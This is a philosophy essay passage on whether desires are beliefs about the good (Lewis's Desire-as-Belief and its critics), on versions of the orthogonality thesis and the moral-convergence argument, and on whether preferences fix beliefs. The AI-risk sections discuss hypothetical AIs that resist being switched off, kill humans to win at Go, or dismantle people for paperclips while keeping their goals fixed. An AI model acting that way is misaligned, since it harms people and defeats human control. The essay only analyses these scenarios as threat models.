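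This defense preserves a link between desires and beliefs about what the agent approves of or expects. Hájek and Pettit admit that such a link may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he surely meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on them. They think Lewis's proof supports that part of Hume's position.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, charges that the proof is unsound. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be, so by Desire as Belief V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. Campbell then applies Jeffrey's averaging rule to a tautology, dividing it first into H and not-H and then into A and not-A, and supposes that the agent learns A. The result is V(A) = P(H|A). Since the thesis also equates V(A) with P(A is good), it follows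 that

P(A is good) = P(H|A)

If that is correct, a credence that A is good is a credence conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it and independence is never lost. The table above would then misdescribe the voter, because it treats "hired" and "it would be good" as propositions that can be true or false in any combination. Campbell concludes that Lewis assumed something a believer in the thesis must deny.

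But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability, except in trivial cases. Campbell acknowledges this, but replies that the older result is controversial and would be a different argument against the thesis. The thesis still faces a problem if "A is good" is an ordinary proposition, true in some possible worlds and false in others. An agent could then learn that either A or "A is good" is true, and the independence that Campbell derives would fail, which is the contradiction Lewis was after. Campbell's argument helps most if "A is good" is not an ordinary proposition, as some philosophers think about "if" sentences.

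### Is the invariance assumption true?

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and look at what the agent can learn. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and they set the probability of the pair equal to the product of the two states' probabilities. Facts are then never evidence about values. Learning that Meane has been hired does not change the voter's credence that this is good, so Desire as Belief and invariance both hold, and they continue to hold whatever further facts the voter learns. The colleague's statement mixes fact with value, so hearing it does not count as learning a fact.

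Bradley and List see no reason to insist on invariance if facts and values are correlated. In that case, someone who learns A also learns something about whether A is good, and may reasonably want A more or less than before. They therefore describe Lewis's argument as "valid only in cases in which it is unsound". A Humean can drop the thesis and keep everything else, but anyone who accepts the thesis must either deny that facts and values are ever correlated or concede that learning A can change how much one wants A.

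Denying the correlation creates a serious problem. If a wise friend tells Daniel that a policy is good, her saying so seems to be some evidence that it is. Bradley and List's model rules this out, because her saying so is a factual matter. Their model also works best for complete descriptions of the facts, and Bradley and List themselves regard the thesis as least objectionable when it is restricted to these. When some facts are left open, a question about what is good may not be about values alone. Whether it would be good to hire Meane, for example, depends partly on what Meane would do in the job.

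Seven years later, Stefánsson and Bradley argued in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2016) that invariance is false in the standard form of Jeffrey's own theory. On the usual interpretation, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A tautology is no news, so its desirability is always zero. Suppose that surviving the day is 20 points better for someone than not surviving. If the chance of survival is 0.5, news of survival is worth +10 and news of death −10, which average to zero. If the chance is 0.9, the values are +2 and −18. As survival becomes certain, the value of the news falls to zero, even though the person is as glad to be alive as ever.

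This is a gap in Lewis's argument, but a Humean can close it by measuring the value of survival itself rather than the value of learning that one will survive. If death is always worth 0 and survival always 20, learning that one will survive changes neither value. A belief that survival is good seems to concern this fixed value, since people do not become less sure that survival is good as it becomes more likely. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that Jeffrey's theory could be reinterpreted to keep invariance, although they prefer to give up invariance.

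Lewis also defended invariance directly. He argued that a fully specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, and that we should value the possibility by that hypothesis rather than by our own opinions. He imagined a possibility in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He said he would have to value it highly, though he gave it negligible credence. Few people would want it to be actual, and a Humean might well take that as a sign that wanting something and supposing it good are different attitudes.

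### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory defends a different view under the same name. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he argues that wanting to do something is the same as believing that one has a normative reason to do it. On this view, wanting to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* is believing that there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it would be fun. Gregory can therefore agree with the Humeans that only desires motivate, while holding that moral judgements are beliefs that motivate. The view would also explain why people who are asked whether they want a spare plane ticket to China think about the sights, the food and the weather rather than their own state of mind.

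Gregory answers the objection that hunger is a desire but not a belief by separating the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat, and identifies only the desire with a belief about reasons. A person can have one without the other, as when someone on a religious fast is hungry but doesn't want food, or when someone who isn't hungry wants dessert.

Weakness of will is a harder case. Sally knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but carries on. Gregory says that she does want to stop, which is why her situation is so frustrating, but that her desire fails to motivate her. Gregory compares the desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk even when it isn't making anyone drunk. That seems right about Sally. The comparison works for severe depression only if the illness blocks a power that the belief still has. If the illness removes that power and leaves the belief intact,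 the belief was never the same thing as the desire.

Gregory leaves Lewis's proof for another occasion, and it is not obvious that the proof applies. The strength of a reason is different from my credence that I have it. I can be certain that I have a reason to read *Foundation* but want to read it only slightly, because the reason is weak. A version of the view that accounted for degrees would need its own formula, and V(A) = P(A is good) would be a poor candidate.

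### What survives without the equation

The equation has a simpler fault that does not depend on invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, will drown unless someone saves them. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and you want both friends saved about twice as much as you want Ann alone saved. The equation then requires your credence that it would be good to save both to be about twice a number that is already close to 1, but a credence cannot exceed 1. The thesis conflates how sure you are that something is good with how good you think it is.

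The economist and philosopher John Broome had already proposed a repair that allows for degrees of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991), how much a rational person desires something equals its expected goodness, the average of its possible degrees of goodness weighted by credence. Someone who thinks a rescue is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10 should want it to degree 7. Broome holds that this is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. Stefánsson and Bradley agree that it is consistent, provided that the content of the propositions about value is not fixed, which is much the same freedom Hájek and Pettit asked for.

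Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), suggest that the anti-Humean could instead avoid Lewis's argument by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams, in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), replies that versions of the argument still succeed on some formulations of the theory, and that the formulation that blocks them is objectionable for other reasons.

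A Humean can accept a rational link between belief and desire. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith holds that to judge an action good is to judge that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. Beliefs and desires remain separate states on this view, but a rational person who judges an action good will come to want to do it. Smith (2024) revises part of this view in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He calls the earlier account of whether reasoning can criticise what people want for its own sake mistaken, and tries to base a better one on the nature of agency.

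Lewis himself left one anti-Humean equation standing:

V(A) = P(G|A)

Here G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and it is the same for every rational agent. This equation never conflicts with updating, because learning A does not change a credence already conditional on A. Lewis called this version of anti-Humeanism "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and, as Campbell notes, did not try to refute it.

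If G is "the sister lives", the equation gives 0.9 for penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it, as in Yudkowsky's example, where her survival is simply what her relative wants. A Humean can therefore use the same equation and treat G as the agent's terminal value. Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about whether every rational agent must have the same G. The stranger who does not care whether the sister lives also obeys all of Jeffrey's rules, so an anti-Humean who thinks the stranger is irrational needs an argument from outside decision theory.

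## What do the different versions of the orthogonality thesis claim?

If some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine intelligent enough to form them might come to want what is right. Writers on AI often cite the orthogonality thesis against this idea, but they state the thesis in several ways, and an objection that refutes one version may not refute another.

### Bostrom's version and Future-Tuesday indifference

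Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point stands for a logically possible agent. One such agent could be highly intelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He writes "more or less any" goal because he accepts some weak constraints. A very simple system may have no room for a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

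Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, and he avoids the word "rationality" on its own because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday indifference. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. If he has to choose on Monday between agony on Tuesday and mild pain on Wednesday, he picks the agony.

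Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. For instance, the man might foresee that on Tuesday morning he will want to back out, and arrange things on Monday so that he can't.

The forum essay *The domain of orthogonality* objects that the man would plan very badly if his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life. That is true, but on Monday his goal is to suffer little on every day except future Tuesdays, and his plan achieves that. The example would count against Bostrom only if the indifference made the man worse at reaching the goals he has.

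### Armstrong's exclusions

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. One exception is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient, and neither will one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another exception is goals that are too complex to hold. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.

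Armstrong excludes all such goals and argues that agents of high intelligence can exist with more or less any of the others. Low intelligence needs no separate argument, because an agent can always be made less intelligent. The goal does not have to be achievable. For example, an agent could try to disprove a basic rule of logic, which would soon lead it to try to show that logic is inconsistent.

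This claim is about which agents are possible, not what happens to an agent's goals as its intelligence grows. Armstrong doesn't think his arguments prove it for agents that people could actually build, and for those he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

One of his arguments relies on the distinction between beliefs and values. Suppose people could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. They could then connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability with some goal G. The second AI asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that best serves G. Together the two systems make up a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must think the Oracle is impossible too. The argument is strongest if the Oracle can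 also suggest options. If it only evaluates options from the weaker AI, the pair is limited to what that AI can come up with.

### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky considers tractable goals, roughly those a mind could work out how to achieve. According to the weak form of the thesis, for any such goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in any special way.

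He explains the strong form by imagining aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to grow food in the meantime. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people who want the money. The strong form would be false if, for example, such an agent had to be slightly less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. It does not imply that an agent could be good at making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because nobody could do that for any payment.

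Jessica Taylor, who rejects the strong form, interprets it in *The obliqueness thesis* as a claim about the amount of code an agent needs:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + *c*

Here K is the complexity of the code and *c* is a constant. If a paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible) needed a lot of extra code to prevent its own reflection from changing its goal, the left side would be larger than the right, and the strong form would be false.

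Neither form concerns how easily human engineers could build the agent, and neither requires that every design can take every goal. For example, AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. A variant called AIXI-tl can care only about its sensory input, so it would be hard to make it want large diamonds to exist in the outside world. Yudkowsky doesn't treat this as a counterexample, because the thesis requires only that at least one possible agent wants such diamonds.

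The table compares these versions with a loose paraphrase that is common in discussions of AI.

| Version | What counts as intelligence | What counts as a goal | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2012) | instrumental rationality | more or less any final goal | possibility, with weak constraints |
| Armstrong (2013), restricted thesis | efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations | final goals that are not too complex and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence | possibility |
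| Yudkowsky, weak form | skill at finding policies that lead to an outcome | any tractable final goal | possibility |
| Yudkowsky, strong form | the same | the same | ease: the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it |
| "Beliefs and values are independent" | beliefs or knowledge, sometimes reason in general | values of any kind | often unstated; can be about how all minds work, or about likelihood |

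The first four versions concern skill at reaching goals, and none requires the agent to be fully rational in a sense that would rule out Parfit's man.

### Why the loose paraphrase is a different claim

The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, meaning how skillfully an agent uses evidence. Intelligence is different from having beliefs, because much of what an agent believes depends on the evidence it has. For example, a mediocre detective who has heard the confession knows more about the crime than a brilliant one who hasn't.

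The paraphrase is also false if "values" includes instrumental values, which depend on beliefs by definition. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky all restrict their claims to final goals.

Even with the word "final" added, the paraphrase would describe how minds work, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. Either could be true without the other. Suppose that every agent has separate beliefs and final goals, but that nothing can become highly intelligent unless it values knowledge for its own sake. Beliefs and desires would then be distinct in every mind, but a highly intelligent agent that cared only about paperclips would be impossible. Conversely, if no real mind divides neatly into beliefs and values, as some critics argue, the orthogonality thesis would still be true as long as for nearly every goal there could be an intelligent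 agent that pursues it. Bostrom explicitly allows for intelligent agents that have nothing like beliefs or desires.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) shows how easily the two claims can be confused. It describes orthogonality as an "absolute separation" between values and intelligence, and counts knowledge as part of intelligence. It then objects that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable objection to an "absolute separation", but it does not show that high intelligence is limited to certain final goals, since a paperclip maximiser would also learn what it needed to make paperclips, such as metallurgy. The paper also describes the thesis as the claim that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal, however trivial, which is close to Bostrom's wording.

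### Possible does not mean likely

Another common mistake is to treat the thesis as a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, distinguishes three claims that people make under the same name:

- Almost any goal can in principle go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have goals hostile to people.
- Intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated, so an AI's goals are almost certain to be incompatible with human life, because only a tiny share of all possible goals are compatible with it.

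The essay's main complaint is that Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the possibility claim, but readers end up believing one of the other two. The name "orthogonality" encourages this, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" also encourages it, because it could mean either that few combinations are impossible or that all of them are about equally likely.

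Two small polls suggest that readers are split on what the thesis claims. In the first, 14 of 16 people answered that, according to the thesis, intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that these respondents might have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is possible, although an early comment may have steered them. The polls are weak evidence of how common the mistake is, because they had few respondents and were sensitive to wording.

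The versions by Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky could all be true even if dangerous AI is rare. It might be rare because nearly all developers want harmless systems and harmless goals are as easy to instil as any others, or because learning itself favours morality. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a hypothesis of Peter Railton's that supports the second possibility. Railton suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations depend on each other, so a system that became highly intelligent would tend to acquire both abilities. As Dung notes, this is strictly compatible with Bostrom's thesis, though it would weaken the case for worrying about AI if the moral ability brought moral goals with it.

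The possibility claim defeats one inference, from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system must have good goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis only in this modest way, describing it as the denial that great capability guarantees any particular final goal. Armstrong likewise says that the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that they must work on a system's goals as well as its intelligence. How likely bad goals are depends on how people build and train AI systems. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for example, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that training and competition would be unlikely to produce one that lasts.

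### A machine that answers only factual questions

When people first hear of the paperclip maximiser, they often ask why something so clever would not realise that paperclips are worthless. Yudkowsky answers that it need not have any opinion about worth. He builds on Hume's observation that statements about what ought to be seem different in kind from statements about what is. We can check an "is" statement such as "It is sunny outside" without first settling whether going outside would be good.

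"How many paperclips will there be if I do this?" is a factual question too. A paperclip maximiser chooses the action *a* for which the following number is highest:

Σₙ *n* × P(*n*|*a*)

Here *n* is a number of paperclips and P(*n*|*a*) is the machine's credence that there will be *n* of them if it does *a*. This is the expected utility formula with the number of paperclips as the utility. The credences are all about matters of fact, and the calculation doesn't involve the idea that paperclips are good. The machine could take a person apart for materials without disagreeing with us about the value of human life, because it never considers that value.

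On this reading, the orthogonality thesis does not require moral relativism. If we watched the machine rewrite its own code and remain a paperclip maximiser, we would learn which code leads to more paperclips, but not whether making paperclips is as justified as helping people.

The machine still has a goal, and that goal can't consist entirely of questions and answers. A program that calculated the best way to make paperclips and then printed the result would answer the same questions but make no paperclips. The maximiser, by contrast, carries out whichever action scores highest. In this debate, that disposition is called its final goal, even though the machine may contain no statement that paperclips matter.

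### The convergence argument

The most direct attack on the thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents would all come to act morally. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's later book about AI, calls a closely related argument the "motivating belief objection". It has three premises:

1. Enough intelligence brings true moral beliefs.
2. Such beliefs motivate any agent that has them.
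3. This motivation wins out over the agent's other motives.

If all three are true, no sufficiently intelligent agent turns people into paperclips, unless morality happens to require it.

The second premise is a strong form of moral internalism, which Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism". He thinks most philosophers now use "internalism" for the weaker view that when I call something right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me.

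In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism. These figures do not show how many hold both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also add a condition, for instance that a moral judgement motivates a person who is psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might not meet that condition.

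The Humean theory of motivation contradicts the second premise. But Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

**Overriding desires.** The agent might have standing desires so strong that they overwhelm whatever its moral beliefs make it want. This denies the third premise. According to the 2014 post, a committed moral realist would probably reply that the moral beliefs would be the overwhelming ones. The everyday evidence for internalism is not enough to support that reply, since people who feel moved to keep a promise do not always keep it.

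Bostrom's answer has a drawback, though. If moral beliefs always motivate a little, an intelligent agent that cared only about paperclips would be impossible. The closest possible agent would strongly want paperclips but also slightly want to do what is right. It might spare humanity if doing so meant giving up only a few paperclips.

**Missing moral beliefs.** An extremely intelligent agent might never form the beliefs in question, perhaps because it lacks some faculty that moral understanding requires. The first premise would then be false. *The domain of orthogonality* objects that an agent whose plans affect people must predict what they will do, and so must grasp the morality that guides them. If moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, studying human behaviour would make the agent moral.

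But an agent may not need moral beliefs of its own to predict how people will act on theirs. An atheist can predict when devout neighbours will fast without believing that anyone should. *The domain of orthogonality* itself allows that an implicit knowledge of morality might not motivate an agent.

Dung makes a similar point about amoralists, people who can write excellent ethics papers but have no inclination to act on them. Strict internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say that these people do not sincerely judge anything to be right. If so, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement.

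This is a serious problem for the convergence argument, because its first two premises seem to rely on different ideas of moral belief. If having a moral belief just means being able to give correct answers to moral questions, intelligence may well lead to moral beliefs, but it is unclear why those beliefs would motivate an agent. If a belief counts as moral only when it motivates the agent, the second premise holds, but it is unclear why intelligence would lead to such beliefs.

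It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system in which nothing works like a human belief or desire. The convergence argument would not apply to such a system, because it would have no beliefs that could motivate it.

This is the least developed of the three suggestions. Bostrom acknowledges that it supports the thesis only if people could make such a system pursue any given final goal, which is much of what he needs to show. It is also hard to see how something without desires could have a final goal, if that means something it wants for its own sake. Under Armstrong's looser definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so an agent that always ends up making ice cream has ice cream among its goals. An alien mind without desires could have goals in this sense, though a critic might say that whatever keeps steering it towards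 ice cream is effectively a desire.

### Does the thesis depend on a definition, or on Hume after all?

Some critics say that Bostrom begs the question. They argue that if "intelligence" means whatever produces beliefs but not desires, then by definition intelligence brings no particular desires, and the thesis adds nothing to our knowledge of machines.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, so the criticism, which would be fair if he used the other definition, does not apply. His definition leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent would also acquire certain desires, and all three premises of the convergence argument could be true of intelligence in his sense. Yudkowsky likewise says that the thesis should be true in practice, not by definition. He adds that changing the definition would not make anyone safer, because a paperclip maximiser would be just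 as able to build huge structures around stars to collect their energy if we refused to call it intelligent.

The critics make a stronger point when they ask what happens to a desire as intelligence increases. If a drug addict became far more intelligent, the craving might not stay the same, and Bostrom's appeal to very strong standing desires gives no reason to think it would. This is a problem for anyone who uses the thesis to predict how a particular system will change, but not for the claim that an intelligent agent with such a craving could exist.

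Another objection is that Bostrom's position is independent of Hume's in name only. A motive is strong or weak only relative to other motives, so if standing desires could always overpower motivating beliefs, then beliefs motivate only weakly and Hume was nearly right. The objection seems correct about overriding desires, at least if Bostrom's claim has to hold for every moral belief an agent could form.

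It is less convincing about missing moral beliefs. Bostrom can accept that moral beliefs motivate irresistibly, which no Humean would, and still hold that an excellent planner might never form any. That position is not the Humean theory of motivation, because it allows some beliefs to motivate, and Hume's claim was about all beliefs, including beliefs about what is good. The same point answers a critic who says that Bostrom is still drawing Hume's distinction by separating thoughts that predict from thoughts that motivate.

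### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental rationality but criticize how people use it. They set out the standard argument for existential risk with two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that it destroys humanity.

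Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" changes meaning between the two steps. The first step is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that the agent takes as given. The conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both steps, and in that case they think one of the steps is false.

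Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it has to reason about things outside the game. It might realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet the standard argument seems to depend on the assumption that it never has thoughts such as "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a mind capable of the first kind of thought would not also reach the second.

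In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both steps need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether some things matter more than winning, but considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", the claim that something matters more than winning is false, so an intelligent machine will reject it.

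The same reasoning applies when an agent considers changing its goal. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it should almost always keep its present goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then agree to change because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

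Müller and Cannon could answer that humans do revise their goals, and that a greater intelligence should be at least as able to. But as Dung points out, being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. Humans also have many goals, so they can criticise one in light of another. A parent who stops playing Go to look after a sick child has compared two things they already care about. This doesn't show that an agent with a single goal would find any reason to give it up.

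Häggström's reply assumes that "matters more" has to mean "matters more by the agent's own goal". But suppose there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and whoever knows them must act on them. Then the Go player could discover that winning is not worth a human life, and stop. Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but he admits that assuming stable final goals to argue against it would be somewhat circular. The dispute over two kinds of intelligence therefore depends on whether the convergence argument's premises are true. If they are, even a purely instrumental planner will become moral once it knows enough, but if they are not, a mind with every human ability to reflect might still go on making paperclips.

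Some positions fall between the two extremes. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, asks how many different goals could be stable end points of a superintelligent AI's reflection. The answer might be nearly all goals, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, only one, as the Tall Order implies, or some number in between. Armstrong's paper uses the term "incompleteness" for the view that no superintelligence humans could design could have goals from certain large categories. This would refute the thesis for such systems, but it would not make them friendly. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that human-friendly goals might be among those a powerful AI could not keep under reflection, perhaps because training can properly supervise only goals about the system's own sensory data. Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome. If it were true,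 the orthogonality thesis would be false of the AI systems people can build, and those systems would be more dangerous.

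## Can an agent's complete preferences show which part is belief and which is value?

The neighbour who saw the walker set out without an umbrella saw only one choice, and that choice could have been a mistake. But even if the neighbour knew the walker's preferences over every option anyone could describe, and the walker never made mistakes, the neighbour might still be unable to work out what the walker believes.

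Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) asks why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. The question matters because people treat the two differently. Yudkowsky, for example, had proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want under ideal conditions, partly by replacing their false beliefs with true ones, while treating their values with much more respect. This plan requires knowing which part of a preference is belief.

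Dai split the question into why expected utility theory describes human preferences even roughly, and why we describe them with one particular pair of probability and utility functions when other pairs would fit the same preferences.

### What a representation theorem shows

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, there are numbers that make those preferences match expected utility. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the options are lotteries with stated odds, so only the utilities have to be worked out. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Both theorems show that the agent prefers things as if it were calculating with these numbers, but neither proof involves anything in the agent's head.

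Some of the axioms only ensure that the agent can rank its options without cycles. Independence is the axiom most responsible for expected utility. In Dai's informal version, what you prefer to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. A commenter suggested as a counterexample that someone might want a Nintendo if they are also getting a Nintendo game, but a PlayStation if they are getting a PlayStation game. This doesn't violate Independence, because the console and the game arrive in the same world. Your preferences would violate it if the console you wanted when a coin landed heads depended on what you would have got if it had landed tails.

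People do violate the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain, and also prefer C to D. On tickets 35–100, A and B give the same prize, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. No utility function can fit these preferences, because preferring B to A requires 34 × U($2,400) to be greater than U($0) + 33 × U($2,500), and preferring C to D requires it to be smaller.

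People who choose B and C still have beliefs about the tickets and still want money. So an agent can have beliefs and values without combining them as the formula requires.

For agents who do satisfy Independence, and some technical conditions, the value of an option is a sum over the possible states of the world:

value of an option = Σₛ w(*s*, *x*ₛ)

Here *x*ₛ is the prize the agent gets in state *s*, and w(*s*, *x*ₛ) is the number assigned to getting that prize in that state. Expected utility theory also splits each w into a probability and a utility, w(*s*, *x*) = P(*s*) × U(*x*). Independence justifies adding the w's across states, but it doesn't determine how much of each w comes from the state's probability and how much from the agent's concern for what happens in it.

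### Savage's assumption about prizes

Savage infers an agent's probabilities from the events on which it chooses to stake a prize. If you would rather win $100 on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this inference works only if the prize is as desirable after heads as after tails. Savage's state neutrality axiom requires that learning the state never changes how an agent ranks the prizes.

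But an agent can rank two prizes the same way in every state and still care more about them in some states than in others. Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, observes that Savage's unique probability also depends on the implicit assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state. Utility that varies with the state is called state-dependent.

Suppose two walkers, Mia and Omar, are deciding about umbrellas. Mia's credence in rain is 1/2. For her, getting wet is worth 2, being dry but encumbered 4, and being dry and free 8, whatever the weather. Omar's credence in rain is 2/3, but everything that happens to him in the rain matters half as much:

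| | Credence in rain | Take it: utility if rain, if dry | Leave it: utility if rain, if dry | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1/2 | 4, 4 | 2, 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Omar | 2/3 | 2, 4 | 1, 8 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

Mia and Omar both leave the umbrella at home. They would also agree about every other option, because Omar's expected utility is always 2/3 of Mia's. His credence in rain is 4/3 of hers and his utilities in rain are half of hers, so rain contributes 2/3 as much to his expected utility as to hers. A dry day also contributes 2/3 as much, because his credence in it is 2/3 of hers and his utilities are the same. Omar even satisfies Savage's axioms, since those are conditions on preferences and his are the same as Mia's.

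Nothing is special about 2/3. Take any new credences P′ that give every state some probability, and set

U′(*s*, *x*) = U(*x*) × P(*s*) / P′(*s*)

The product of credence and utility is then the same as before in every state. An observer could describe Mia as 99 per cent sure of rain if they also described her as almost indifferent to what happens when it rains. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, concludes that even a complete record of preferences over such options can't identify an agent's beliefs, and that assuming state-independent utility amounts to choosing one description arbitrarily.

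The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is gravely ill. Money may be worth much less to the man if she dies, so his bets on her survival are a poor guide to how likely he thinks it is. Savage replied that the problem was serious but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Financial analysts routinely use this kind of exchange between probability and utility. Suppose a recession and a boom are equally likely next year, and an extra pound is worth twice as much to investors in a recession, when they are poorer. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays £1 only in a recession should sell for about 67p, and one that pays £1 only in a boom for about 33p. Analysts treat these prices as probabilities, called the risk-neutral measure, and value a pound equally in both cases. This gives the right prices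 for more complicated contracts, although no investor thinks the chance of a recession is two thirds. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* repeats a related warning from the economics blogger Noah Smith that a bet may not show what someone believes if it hedges a risk they already face. For example, a builder who bets on a recession may only want to have some money if work becomes scarce.

### Taylor's derivation

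Jessica Taylor used the same exchange in 2024 to argue that beliefs and values are "dual", meaning that an observer can move complexity from one to the other. Taylor starts with an agent that has a credence P(*w*) in each world *w* and a utility U(*o*) for each outcome *o*. The next step is to pick any condition *e*, double the weight of the worlds where *e* holds, and rescale so that the credences still add up to 1. To compensate, the new utility function is

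U′(*o*) = U(*o*) / (1 + [*e*(*w*)])

where [*e*(*w*)] is 1 if *e* holds in *w* and 0 if it doesn't. If *e* is "it rains", this turns Mia into Omar.

The equation is flawed as written because its left side depends only on the outcome, while its right side also depends on the world. This is harmless if every outcome determines whether *e* holds, but "dry but encumbered" can occur in either weather, so its new utility would have to be both 2 and 4. The derivation works if utility can also depend on the world, written U′(*o*, *w*), but then it shows only that beliefs and values are interchangeable for someone who has already dropped Savage's assumption. Taylor treats the duality as one of the weaker arguments for a wider thesis about how intelligence and values are related.

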